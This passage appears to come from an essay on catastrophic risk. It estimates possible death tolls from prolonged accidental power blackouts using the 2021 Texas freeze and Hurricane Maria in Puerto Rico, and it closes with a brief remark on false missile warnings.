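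During a severe cold spell in February 2021, Texas cut off electricity to some gas facilities that supplied its power stations, which deepened the power shortage. The grid operator said the system had come within five minutes of a total collapse. Millions of people lost power, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Many of those deaths were due to the cold, but it is hard to say how many people would have survived if the power had stayed on.

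After Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, some areas waited almost a year for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first five months or so, with a margin of roughly 300 either way. That is about 0.09 per cent of the population. The same proportion of 50 million people would be

50,000,000 × 0.0009 = 45,000 deaths.

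This figure is an illustration, not a forecast. The hurricane also blocked roads and damaged homes, so the figure would be too high for a blackout alone. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food and engineers from the mainland, and a country whose neighbours had also lost power might receive much less.

An accidental failure could therefore plausibly kill hundreds of people if it cut off a large country's electricity for several days in extreme weather. To kill tens of thousands, it would probably have to last for weeks, cover an area too large for outside help, and either damage equipment or continue despite repeated attempts to restart the grid. No documented accident of this kind has met all those conditions. The heavy tail in blackout sizes is a reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it is not enough to estimate its probability, because records of failures that ended before the reserves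 ran out contain little information about what happens afterwards.

The good record of repairs is also no reassurance about false missile warnings. Engineers eventually found NORAD's faulty chip, but that would not have helped if leaders had already launched missiles.
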